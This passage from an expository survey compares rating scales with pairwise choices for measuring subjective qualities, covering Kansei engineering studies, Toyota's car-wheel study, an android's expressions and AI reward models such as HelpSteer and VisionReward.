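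The relative format looks clearly better, but it also collected more data. Each person made 15 × 20 = 300 judgements instead of 6 × 20 = 120, and each panel appeared in five comparisons. Averaging several judgements reduces random error in any format. Park estimates that the relative format took three to five times as long as rating panel by panel. A fairer test would use the extra time for repeated ratings of each panel and measure whether they distinguished the leathers just as well.

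*Comparing Semantic Differential Methods in Affective Engineering Processes* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2020) compares the formats on seven adjective pairs, in what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers checked how closely the scores followed physical measurements of the leather. For stickiness, the correlation was 0.32 in the relative format, 0.11 panel by panel and −0.10 scale by scale. For ruggedness, the relative format did slightly worse than the other two. Overall, they judged the relative format slightly better than rating scale by scale, and both better than rating panel by panel.

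Leather that gives way more under pressure should feel softer, and the two rating formats showed a weak correlation in that direction (0.15 and 0.17), but in the relative format the correlation was negative (−0.18). Yet softness was the only one of the seven qualities for which participants reported a reliable difference between formats in how easily they could tell the panels apart, and they rated the relative format highest. Evidently, people can feel more confident in a format without giving answers that match the measurements better.

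### Objections to adjective scales

Researchers usually treat the steps of a rating scale as equal when they average ratings or use them in a regression. Ahmad and colleagues object that ratings are at best ordinal, meaning they show only an order. They cite a 1969 article by Heise on the assumption that two opposed adjectives lie equally far from the neutral point. If "ugly" is a stronger word than "attractive", a step from the middle towards "ugly" is larger than a step towards "attractive".

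People may also not use all the steps on a rating scale. As someone's impression of a texture improves, their most likely answer on a seven-point scale should move from 4 to 5 to 6. Ahmad's rating studies found many scales on which the steps did not follow this order. The thesis presents the absence of this problem as an advantage of choosing, but the problem can't occur in a choice between two products because there is only one boundary between the answers.

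Replacing the steps with a slider creates other problems. Dasmeh, Koleini Mamaghani and Hassani-Abharian (2025), in *Comparison Between Discrete and Analog Semantic Differential Scales Accuracies in Kansei Engineering*, had 26 design students rate photographs of nine reception chairs on five-point scales and another 23 use sliders. Fewer slider answers fell in the middle than on either side. The slider's button started in the middle, and the researchers suspect that people thought they had to move it for their answer to count.

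Average scores were also higher in the group that used five-point scales than in the group that used sliders. Dasmeh and colleagues conclude that at least one format must contain errors. But they converted the five-point answers to a scale of 0 to 100. If they did this by multiplying answers from 1 to 5 by 20, the middle answer became 60, while the middle of the slider was 50. That alone could explain much of the difference.

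Another problem is that the two ends of a scale may not be opposites. In 1963, Mordkoff tested the assumption that they are. The chair study took adjectives from customers' reviews and found an opposite for each in a dictionary, which produced the pair "decorative–applicable", where "applicable" roughly means practical. A rater who finds a chair both decorative and practical has to mark the middle of this scale, and so does a rater who finds it neither. Two separate scales, each running from "not at all" to "very", would distinguish these raters.

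A scale's meaning can also change with the object being rated, as "warm" does between a lamp and a blanket. This is another reason to limit each study to one type of product.

Choosing solves only some of these problems. It doesn't require a scale with equal steps or a pair of opposite adjectives. But the listeners who disagreed about what makes a vacuum cleaner sound "reliable" would still disagree if they had to choose the more reliable of two sounds.

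### Objections to pairs

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n products, so doubling the number of products roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Comparing every pair of the 16 electrical enclosures on all 11 words would have taken 120 × 11 = 1,320 choices instead of 176 ratings. Even at four seconds each, that is almost an hour and a half. Researchers can divide the pairs among participants, but they then learn less about each person's taste.

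Choices also rank products without showing how good any of them is, as with the goldfish poems. Researchers can address this by including a product whose reputation they already know. If a new enclosure loses to a cabinet that customers have complained about, the manufacturer knows to start the design again.

A clear favourite makes the gap in preference between two chocolates harder to estimate precisely. For a given number of independent choices, the precision of the estimated gap, in logits, depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share who pick the winner. This is 0.25 when people split evenly and about 0.08 when 91% pick the Ferrero Rocher over the Milky Way, so researchers need about three times as many choices to measure the second gap as precisely as the first. If everyone picks the same chocolate, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and more unanimous choices won't change that.

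Close pairs give more information per choice, so it makes sense to collect more of them. Another solution is to ask how large the difference is, as in the relative format for the instrument panels. Raters of AI answers sometimes report the size of the difference too, although most developers keep only the record of which answer won.

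## Choosing in pairs on affective qualities: Toyota's car wheels and an android's face

Researchers can ask people which of two products better fits a description instead of which one they prefer. The Leeds participants picked the chocolate that better fitted a statement, and a team at the Toyota Research Institute in California has since had people compare car wheels in the same way on a much larger scale, with questions such as "Which wheel better represents rugged?" In *Deconstructing Taste*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their approach directly with reward models. They point out that a model trained on preferences between whole images can reproduce popular styles without showing designers what makes them popular. They therefore kept the adjectives of Kansei engineering but replaced the rating scales with choices.

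### 575,520 choices between wheels

The researchers started with 25 style words from earlier work and, after consulting six car designers, kept nine: aerodynamic, classic, dynamic, elegant, futuristic, luxury, rugged, sleek and sporty. They collected 1,000 images of wheels sold in the United States between 2016 and 2023, then removed the logos and converted the images to greyscale so that brand and colour, such as a bright red brake calliper, would not influence participants. In the Leeds study, by contrast, participants could see that they were looking at a Ferrero Rocher. A program grouped the wheels by appearance, and the researchers kept 80 that were typical of their groups.

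Eighty wheels make 3,160 pairs. Each of 2,398 people saw 240 pairs drawn at random, which gave 575,520 choices, or about 20 per pair for each of the nine words. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model for each word, so every wheel has nine scores, whereas a standard reward model would give it one.

*The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) argues for collecting impressions through comparisons, because people judge feelings by comparison even when they fill in a rating scale. Someone who rates a wheel's ruggedness compares it with the wheels they have just seen and with others they remember, so a 5 early in the session may not mean the same as a 5 near the end. When people choose between two wheels, researchers at least know which wheels they were asked to compare. In experiments the paper cites on the intensity of emotions, reliability was 0.94 to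 0.98 for comparisons and 0.82 to 0.87 for numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect. But people in those experiments also reported *how much* more intense one emotion was, from "just barely more" to "very much more", while Toyota's participants could only choose one wheel from each pair.

### Spokes that look dynamic

In a separate task, 315 people each recorded the design features of 20 wheels. Hong and colleagues then ran a regression for each word, much as in Kansei engineering, but with Bradley–Terry scores instead of average ratings. The table shows some of the clearer results.

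| Feature | Raised the score for | Lowered the score for |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes that split into a V or Y, or run in parallel pairs | aerodynamic, dynamic, elegant, luxury, sleek | |
| Spokes that slant or curve in one direction | aerodynamic, dynamic | |
| Two different sets of spokes, one on top of the other | dynamic, futuristic | classic |
| A brighter surface | | rugged, sporty |

Layered spokes raised a wheel's score for "futuristic" by 0.77 and lowered its score for "classic" by 0.75. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts that people will choose a wheel with layered spokes over an otherwise identical one 68% of the time for "futuristic" and 32% of the time for "classic".

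Despite the half a million choices, the evidence for any one feature is limited, because each regression covers only 80 wheels. If layered spokes had no effect on "dynamic" or "classic", results this strong would still occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested many features on nine words, which makes chance findings more likely. The wheels were also real products, so a manufacturer may have paired layered spokes with a dark finish, which would make their effects hard to separate.

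The researchers also had a program measure the brightness, texture and line directions of each image. These measurements predicted some words but were almost useless for "aerodynamic", "elegant" and "sleek". The features that human annotators recognised, which designers already have names for, predicted those words better.

### Sporty, elegant and luxurious wheels

The scores for luxury, elegant, sporty and dynamic were strongly correlated. This limits what a designer can learn from the nine words, because someone who wants a wheel to look sporty but not luxurious gets two similar lists of features. It would help to scale the two sets of scores to the same spread, subtract one from the other, and look for features that predict the difference.

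The overlap may be real, since the same look may suggest both speed and expense. Wheels with strong contrast between light and dark areas tended to score well on all four words. But when the word was flattering, participants may also have picked whichever wheel they liked better. The survey ended by asking which visual features people had used to choose the more sporty (or rugged, or elegant) wheel, which suggests that each person judged only one word. If so, nobody carried a favourite over from "sporty" to "luxury", but different people could still have picked the same wheels for different words because they found them attractive.

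Liking can't fully explain the scores, since those for "classic" and "futuristic" were strongly opposed and both words can be compliments. The researchers didn't ask which wheel people would rather have, so we can't tell how much liking does explain. *Modeling Aesthetic Preferences in 3D Shapes* (2025) fits Bradley–Terry scores to people's overall aesthetic preferences between shapes, but has no comparisons on named qualities. In the dataset from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), people compare each pair of AI-generated images both overall and on aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt.

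A tenth question would have added about 64,000 choices to Toyota's study and let the researchers check whether people want the sportiest wheel or a moderately sporty one.

As with any Bradley–Terry model, the scores have no zero point, so people might not find even the highest-scoring wheel on "rugged" to be rugged. Scores also can't be compared across qualities, so a wheel that scores 1 on both "rugged" and "sporty" isn't necessarily as rugged as it is sporty.

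### What a small spread means

Hong and colleagues also used the spread of the scores to measure how consistently people link a wheel to a word. If nearly everyone picks the same wheels as sporty, those wheels score much higher than the rest. The last column below shows how often a wheel a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking would beat one a quarter of the way from the bottom, as predicted from the published scores.

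| Word | Standard deviation of scores | Upper wheel beats lower wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Sporty | 0.698 | 69% |
| Luxury | 0.584 | 65% |
| Elegant | 0.527 | 62% |
| Rugged | 0.451 | 66% |
| Aerodynamic | 0.388 | 60% |

"Sporty" and "aerodynamic" are at opposite ends on both measures, while the order of "rugged" and "elegant" depends on the measure. "Rugged" has a smaller standard deviation, but its middling wheels are easier to tell apart. The lowest score for "elegant" is −2.35, compared with −0.91 for "rugged", so a few wheels that hardly anyone found elegant account for much of the difference in standard deviation.

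The researchers suggest that a small spread may mean people are choosing almost at random, or that subgroups attach different meanings to the word. "Aerodynamic" could easily divide people, because an engineer might choose a nearly closed disc while someone else chooses spokes that look like turbine blades. Hong and colleagues suspect that "sleek" has a similar problem, since people also use it to describe trains and polished ceramics. A third possibility is that the 80 wheels look about equally aerodynamic and people agree that they do.

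The researchers looked for clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of numbers has more than one peak. They found no sign of a second peak for any word. But they ran the test on the wheels' scores, and each wheel has only one score per word, pooled from everyone who judged it. The test can therefore show whether the wheels fall into clusters, but not whether the people do.

Suppose half the participants find closed wheels more aerodynamic and the other half find open wheels more so, to the same degree. In the pooled data, every wheel is chosen in about half its comparisons and scores close to zero. The distribution of scores has one peak, although the participants are evenly divided. Now suppose everyone finds closed wheels more aerodynamic. The closed wheels score high and the open ones low, which could produce two peaks even though nobody disagrees.

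Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the dip test can't distinguish randomness from subgroups, though they attribute this partly to sample size. More participants would not help, because pooling the choices has already removed the information needed to tell the two apart, but the individual choices may still contain it. Each person saw each wheel about six times on average, so checking whether someone who picks closed wheels in one half of their pairs also picks them in the other half could separate differences between people from random error. The researchers themselves suggest fitting models of subgroups.

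For the researchers' other measure of shared meaning, GPT-5.2, a vision-language model, described each wheel, and a program calculated how close these descriptions were in meaning to the features participants said they had used. The match was closer for "classic", "rugged" and "sporty" than for "elegant", "dynamic" and "sleek", and the researchers take a close match as a sign that people share the same visual cues. By this measure, people agree more about "rugged" than about "dynamic", but the spread of the scores suggests the reverse. Neither measure compares participants with one another, which would be the obvious way to test whether they agree.

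Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they model taste in aggregate and leave out stable differences between people. They also did not model cultural background, which they say shapes how people interpret style words. Their scores describe what an average participant would call sporty, which may be enough for a manufacturer that sells the same wheels to everyone.

### Keeping track of who chose

Researchers can use pairwise choices without pooling everyone's answers. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States to compare 400 street photographs on ten questions, including which place looked safer, livelier or more beautiful. They recorded each person's age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and personality, and calculated separate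 scores for different groups.

Quintana and colleagues found that men and women differed over which streets looked safe when all five countries were combined. Americans' answers differed by four of the five demographic characteristics, while answers in Chile and Singapore showed no demographic differences. Eight demographic differences were significant, out of up to 300 tests (five characteristics × ten questions × six sets of participants, counting each country and everyone together). Chance alone could produce that many at an uncorrected 5% threshold. The researchers avoid firm conclusions.

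The study also shows that splitting participants into groups can leave few comparisons per photograph. Its 50,000 comparisons come to 5,000 per question, so each photograph appeared in about 25 comparisons on safety. Dividing the participants by country and gender leaves two or three comparisons per photograph in each group. The researchers required at least four, although they cite a recommendation of 22 for reliable scores.

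How much groups differ also depends on the quality being judged. Quintana, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed up on one of the ten questions, "Which place looks greener?", in *It is not always greener on the other side*. They found that demographics and personality mattered little, but that where people lived did matter. For greenness, but not for elegance, researchers can check people's choices against a measurement, the share of each photograph that shows vegetation, and the two were consistently correlated.

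### Teaching an android to smile

Toyota's researchers used their scores to explain how existing wheels look. A team in Japan used choices about named emotions to create new facial expressions for an android called Nikola. Nikola has a child's face, silicone skin and 35 air-powered actuators, most of which move the face.

The team first optimised the android's expressions using an emotion recogniser instead of people's choices. *Optimizing Facial Expressions of an Android Robot Effectively* (Yang, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that set the actuators, photographed the face, and scored the photograph with a recogniser trained on human faces. The program searched for the settings that scored highest for each emotion. Forty people later rated the results. The search had improved on hand-designed expressions for anger, disgust, sadness and surprise, but its happy faces looked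 *less* happy than the hand-designed ones. Among the happy faces that people rated, those the recogniser scored higher tended to get lower ratings. Training a chatbot against a flawed reward model could likewise raise its scores while making its responses worse in people's judgement.

*HAPI* (Human Affective Pairwise Impressions; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by learning the score from people's judgments of the android itself. Six annotators, five of them students at Kyoto University, compared 100 varied images from the earlier kind of search, two at a time, and picked the stronger expression of a given emotion.

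One hundred images make 4,950 pairs, too many for one person to judge for each of six emotions. The researchers therefore used merge sort, which divides the images into small piles, puts each pile in order, and merges two piles at a time by repeatedly comparing the top image of each. This takes at most 573 comparisons per emotion because some pairs are never shown. If a person finds A happier than B and B happier than C, the procedure places A above C on the assumption that the person would agree.

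The researchers report that the final rankings agreed perfectly with the choices used to produce them. The procedure guarantees this because it skips every pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so annotators can't contradict themselves. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the annotators would give the same answers again, or that they agreed with one another.

The researchers then trained one neural network per emotion to score each image. The predicted probability of a choice depended on the difference between the two images' scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. HAPI is therefore in effect six reward models for faces, and Yang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback inspired the design. On images left out of training, HAPI predicted the annotators' choices more than 80% of the time for most emotions.

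As the researchers describe the network, its scores lie between 0 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 1, which limits the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring face to 73%, even for a pair on which everyone would agree. The scores are a poor guide to how many people would choose a face, but the search depends only on which face scores higher.

To find an expression, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each attempt is slow. After every photograph, the program updated its estimate of how the score depended on the actuator settings. It then tried settings where the estimated score was high or the estimate was uncertain. Each emotion took 300 attempts and about 20 minutes.

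### Checking choices with ratings

The team went back to rating scales to test the result. Thirty-three new people rated 36 images from 1 to 7 on how strongly each one showed each of the six emotions. The table compares the HAPI-guided faces with the other two kinds.

| Emotion | Compared with faces guided by the recogniser | Compared with hand-designed faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | stronger | stronger |
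| Happiness | stronger | stronger |
| Surprise | stronger | stronger |
| Disgust | no clear difference | stronger |
| Sadness | no clear difference | stronger |
| Fear | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Pairwise choices only compare faces with each other, so researchers needed the ratings to tell whether a face conveyed the intended emotion. Merge sort always puts some face at the top of the ranking for fear, and the search always returns a winner, even if none of the faces looks frightened. Asking about all six emotions also lets researchers see whether a supposedly frightened face looks surprised instead. Yang and colleagues suspect that the hardware is part of the problem with fear and sadness, since the actuator that pulls the corners of the lips needs repair or replacement, and more preference data would not fix that.

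The improvement in happiness is good evidence that six people's judgements of the android's own face can be more useful than a recogniser trained on 28,709 images of other faces. It is weaker evidence that choosing between images works better than rating them. Unlike the recogniser, HAPI learned from images of the android, and its training data also had a different format. Either difference could explain the improvement. To separate them, the researchers could have the same annotators rate the 100 images and train a second network on the ratings.

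Pooling the six annotators' choices seems to have done little harm in the case of happiness, because strangers also saw the resulting faces as happier. People probably agree more about which smile is stronger than about which wheel looks aerodynamic. But the annotators and the 33 raters judged only how strong the expressions were, not whether they were "realistic and socially resonant", as the researchers describe them. Some people may find the android's broadest smile unsettling, and a model trained to make smiles stronger couldn't learn at what point they become so.

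## Reward models that score separate attributes: HelpSteer and VisionReward

HAPI gives an android's face a separate score for each of six emotions. Some reward models similarly score a chatbot's answer or an AI-generated image on several attributes. These models also need a way to combine the scores so that a developer can choose between two answers.

### Five scores for each answer

Nvidia began collecting attribute scores because existing datasets recorded which answers people found more helpful but not why. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) warned in *HelpSteer* that a reward model trained on such data can learn to favour long answers even when the extra length doesn't help. Their raters therefore scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness.

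For the second version, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 people in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes, with at least three people per answer. The table shows how well raters agreed before and after quality control, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
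|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Unlike the students in the Chopin study, these raters agreed more about helpfulness, an overall judgement, than about verbosity, a description. One likely reason is that helpfulness depended heavily on correctness, which raters can often check. Another is that most answers were about equally coherent (averaging 3.64 out of 4), which makes agreement hard to detect.

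To control quality, Nvidia discarded prompts on which raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Nvidia and its contractor threw out about half of all the annotations they had collected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal preference rather than misunderstanding. Discarding disagreement probably removes mistakes when the prompt asks for a historical date, but with a request for a poem about a goldfish, it may remove the differences in taste that a personalised reward model would need.

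### Training on ratings and on choices

Nvidia also had raters choose between the same pairs of answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A rater first scored both answers, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters could reject both as invalid, but they couldn't call them equally good.

With both kinds of data, the researchers could compare ways of training a reward model. A regression model predicts the rating itself, and its loss is the squared error:

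regression loss = (predicted rating − actual rating)²

If raters give an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. The other models learn from the choices. Write Δ for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, σ(x) for 1 / [1 + exp(−x)], and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The researchers tried three losses:

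ordinary Bradley–Terry loss = −ln σ(Δ)

margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m ln σ(Δ)

Suppose goldfish poem A scores 0.8 higher than poem B and a rater chooses A. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores further apart.

| Rater's answer | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| A is better | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| A is much better | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

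The ordinary loss does not account for the strength of a preference. The scaled loss counts "much better" as three identical choices, so its push still fades as the gap grows. When A is 4 points ahead, the push from "much better" is 0.05 under the scaled loss but 0.27 under the margin loss, which sets a target gap of at least about 3 for that rating.

When a reward model's training loss weights preferences by strength, its scores may no longer predict how often people choose each response. Suppose 69 people in 100 find poem A slightly better and the other 31 find poem B much better. If a developer applied the scaled loss to each person's choice, A would have a weight of 69 and B a weight of 31 × 3 = 93. The model would predict a 43% chance of choosing A, although 69% of people chose it. A developer might still use this weighting to make intense preferences count for more.

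Nvidia avoided this by averaging the raters' answers before training. It also left out pairs whose average rounded to zero. The average for these 100 people would be 0.24 in favour of B, so their pair would be left out. A pair that divides people sharply can therefore disappear from the training data. In practice, Nvidia had three to five raters per pair and kept the three who agreed most. These steps raised the agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88.

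Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry with scaled loss | 93.7 |

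After a further adjustment, the combined model scored 94.1, the best on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The researchers concluded that ratings and choices work about equally well if the model uses all the information in them, including how strong each preference is, and that combining the two works better. The first conclusion is safer than the second, because with this number of pairs, chance alone shifts a score by about half a point. The scores of 93.0 and 92.7 are therefore effectively equal, and the combined model's lead is small.

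In 2025, Nvidia's own researchers called RewardBench no longer relevant, partly because the best models scored above 95% and partly because accidental clues, such as the formatting of mathematical answers, could reveal the preferred answer. The benchmark also mostly tests correctness, safety and instruction following, so it was never a good test of whether ratings or choices capture taste better.

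Two other findings are more useful for subjective qualities. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale is evidently too coarse for many close comparisons. But regression scores have a fixed meaning (4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful), while scores from the best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark. A developer can discard every answer that a regression model scores below 3, but no such threshold makes sense for the Bradley–Terry scores.

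### HelpSteer3 and its successors

Nvidia's next dataset dropped the attribute scores. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compare answers, say how strongly they preferred one, and explain why in a sentence or two. The 40,476 comparisons include some on programming and science and some in 13 languages besides English. The researchers again removed pairs with large disagreements, partly because they considered the task "overly subjective".

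The new data show a weakness of strength-weighted losses. Most raters worked for one contractor, and their ratings clustered around "better" for one side or the other. Raters in the multilingual part worked for a different contractor, and their averaged ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained people to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with less difference between the answers. If the training caused the difference, the scaled loss gives some raters more influence because of their response style. Pairwise choices avoid this problem only when raters aren't also asked how much better one item is.

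Graded options can still be worthwhile for raters. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has raters score two answers from 1 to 5 and then compare them on a five-point scale. *Command A* (2025) reports that taking the strength of preferences into account did not change how Cohere's models ranked, but that the extra options made raters more confident in their answers.

Nvidia now uses reward models that write out a comparison before choosing. In 2024, models of this kind did worse than the others, scoring 90.0 or less on RewardBench. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a newer one that learns from HelpSteer3 and other data. Its training rewards it for matching both the human ranking of two answers and the helpfulness score of each, so it combines the two formats much as the best model of 2024 did. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, such a model compares every pair of a chatbot's answers to the same prompt, and concise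 answers that are also good earn a bonus. Nvidia thus handles length with a separate rule instead of a human score for verbosity. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chatbot first practises on tasks with checkable answers, then learns from human feedback, partly to improve "overall interaction quality".

### When ratings and choices disagree

In HelpSteer2, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. But each rater scored both answers just before choosing between them, and someone who has given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will probably choose the first.

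Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, pairwise comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

| Ratings | Choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One answer wins | The same answer wins | 27.3% |
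| Tie | Tie | 13.3% |
| Tie | One answer wins | 27.5% |
| One answer wins | Tie | 17.5% |
| One answer wins | The other answer wins | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involve a tie. Outright reversals make up 14.2% of pairs. That is still a lot, because when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The two formats matched in 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from unrelated judgements with the same shares of ties and wins.

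The experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because people also disagree when they use the same format. In a separate check, a fourth person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. All the answers came from one small language model, so many pairs were probably close in quality. In HelpSteer2, the two answers always came from different sources, and Nvidia removed the pairs that raters disagreed about most. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two studies. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to ask the same people for the same kind of judgement twice and measure how often they contradict themselves.

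Some of the disagreements suggest that people look for different things. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and people judged the picks against answers from another OpenAI model. When people compared answers in pairs, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, against 33.9% for an answer drawn at random. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models improved on random answers by 4.3 and 5 percentage points, a negligible difference between them. A developer who trains on choices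 and tests only with choices may therefore overestimate the benefit.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had the same people use both formats. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They rated brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality from 1 to 5, and compared paintings in pairs on each quality. On a measure where 1 means all the experts ranked the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage of comparisons tended to be largest for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

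The experts made 45,900 choices but only 3,750 ratings, which alone could make the choices look more reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained with equal numbers of judgements. The coarse rating scale could still explain part of the advantage, since an expert who sorts 50 paintings into five scores has to give many of them the same score. Agreement also doesn't prove that choices are closer to what the experts think, since people can agree on a superficial cue.

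Zhao and colleagues also found a way to give the choices a fixed level. They selected paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as anchors. Each painting's position from the choices, q, becomes a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

The anchors determine a and b. If a is 1 and b is 0, a painting at q = 0 scores 3 and one at q = 2 scores about 4.5. The researchers calculated the positions in two ways, and the resulting scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. The same method could show whether both goldfish poems are very bad. It would need only a few ratings that people agree on, though these may be hard to find for some kinds of output.

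AI models also seem to judge better when they compare items than when they rate each one separately. Zhao and colleagues tested a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the paintings. Its rankings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.50 when it rated each painting and at 0.64 when it compared them, though the test slightly favours comparing because the order of the experts' scores also came from choices. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a similar gap for a reward model that judges robots' performance. The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.42 when it scored attempts singly and at 0.55 when it compared them.

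### Yes-or-no questions about images

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) breaks quality into much smaller parts than HelpSteer2 does. It judges an image using about 60 yes-or-no questions on composition, quality, fidelity, safety, emotion and whether the image matches the prompt. Examples are "Is the main subject prominent?" and "Are the colors not dark?" The video version has 64 questions and adds topics such as movement and physics. Human raters answered about three million questions on 48,000 images, with 89% consistency, and the researchers trained a vision-language model to give the same answers.

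To score an image, VisionReward adds up the weights of the questions with the answer yes:

R = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>x<sub>N</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. The researchers learned the weights from 44,000 human choices between images, using logistic regression:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)

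This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with a score that people can break down into its parts. The following example uses the published weights and invented images. The prompt asks for a cat asleep on a piano. Image A shows that but is dull, while image B is a charming picture of a cat on a sofa. Both images get the same answers to all the other questions.

| Question | Weight | Image A | Image B |
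|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 | yes | no |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | no | yes |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 | no | yes |
| Can it evoke a very positive emotional response? | 0.051 | no | yes |
| Total | | 2.354 | 0.393 |

The difference is 1.961, so the model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. If B also showed the cat on a piano, B would lead by 0.393, and the model would predict that 60% choose B. The weight for matching the prompt is larger than the sum of all the other published weights for images (2.244).

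The calculation closely resembles the regression on steering-wheel features (quantification theory type I), but it uses answers to yes-or-no questions instead of features such as spokes and rims, and choices instead of ratings. Xu and colleagues don't make this comparison. The two methods differ in how useful their results are to a designer, because a yes to "Is the background beautiful?" is itself a judgement and doesn't tell an artist what to change, whereas a designer can order a wheel with three spokes.

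Several questions cover degrees of the same quality, so the score can rise by a different amount at each degree. An image gains 0.583 for not being empty, another 0.211 for not being monotonous, 0.044 for being rich in content and 0.056 for being very rich. Some content is nearly essential, but extra content adds little. The researchers set all negative weights to zero, so the score can level off as a quality increases but never fall. The model therefore can't represent the preferences of people who find very rich images cluttered or who prefer asymmetrical ones.

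Once the questions have answers, estimating the weights takes little data. On one public test set, the model predicted 77.6% of human choices after learning from 200 pairs and 81.3% after 4,000, with no further gain from 8,000. This suggests that a developer could estimate separate weights for different groups, or even for one person willing to judge a few hundred pairs.

### Learning each quality from choices

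The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) is another image reward model with several scores, but it learns all of them from choices. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* describes one neural network trained on 918,315 choices about aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall preference. To score an image on each quality, the network uses only the words of the prompt relevant to that quality. It learns the overall score from overall choices instead of adding up the other three, so nobody has to set weights, but there are also no weights to show how people trade aesthetics against match to the prompt.

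Xu and colleagues compared how often the two models predicted people's choices:

| Test set | VisionReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|
| Images, existing public set | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Images, Xu and colleagues' own set | 59.5% | 50.7% |
| Videos, Xu and colleagues' own set | 72.1% | 58.9% |

MPS was slightly better than VisionReward on the public images. On the researchers' own images, VisionReward was far ahead of MPS but only two percentage points ahead of an older model, PickScore, and with 500 pairs that gap could easily be chance. Breaking preferences into questions made the score easier to explain but did not clearly make it more accurate for images. VisionReward's clearest advantage is on videos of about six seconds, which MPS, a model for still images, was not designed to score.

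*SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, argues that yes-or-no answers make VisionReward's scores too coarse for fine ranking. Two images with the same answers receive the same score, even if everyone prefers one of them. The study also criticises the alternatives, because choices between two videos become noisy when the videos are about equally good, and ratings do when a video falls between two points on the scale.

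Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in a 2026 model. They had Qwen3-VL-8B compare unlabelled Chinese paintings, converted its choices into scores, and trained the same model to predict those scores directly. It could then score new paintings on five qualities without comparing them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' rose from 0.50 to 0.71. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.75 by simply rating the paintings, so a specialised aesthetic model may not be worth training if a large general one is affordable.

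### Turning several scores into one decision

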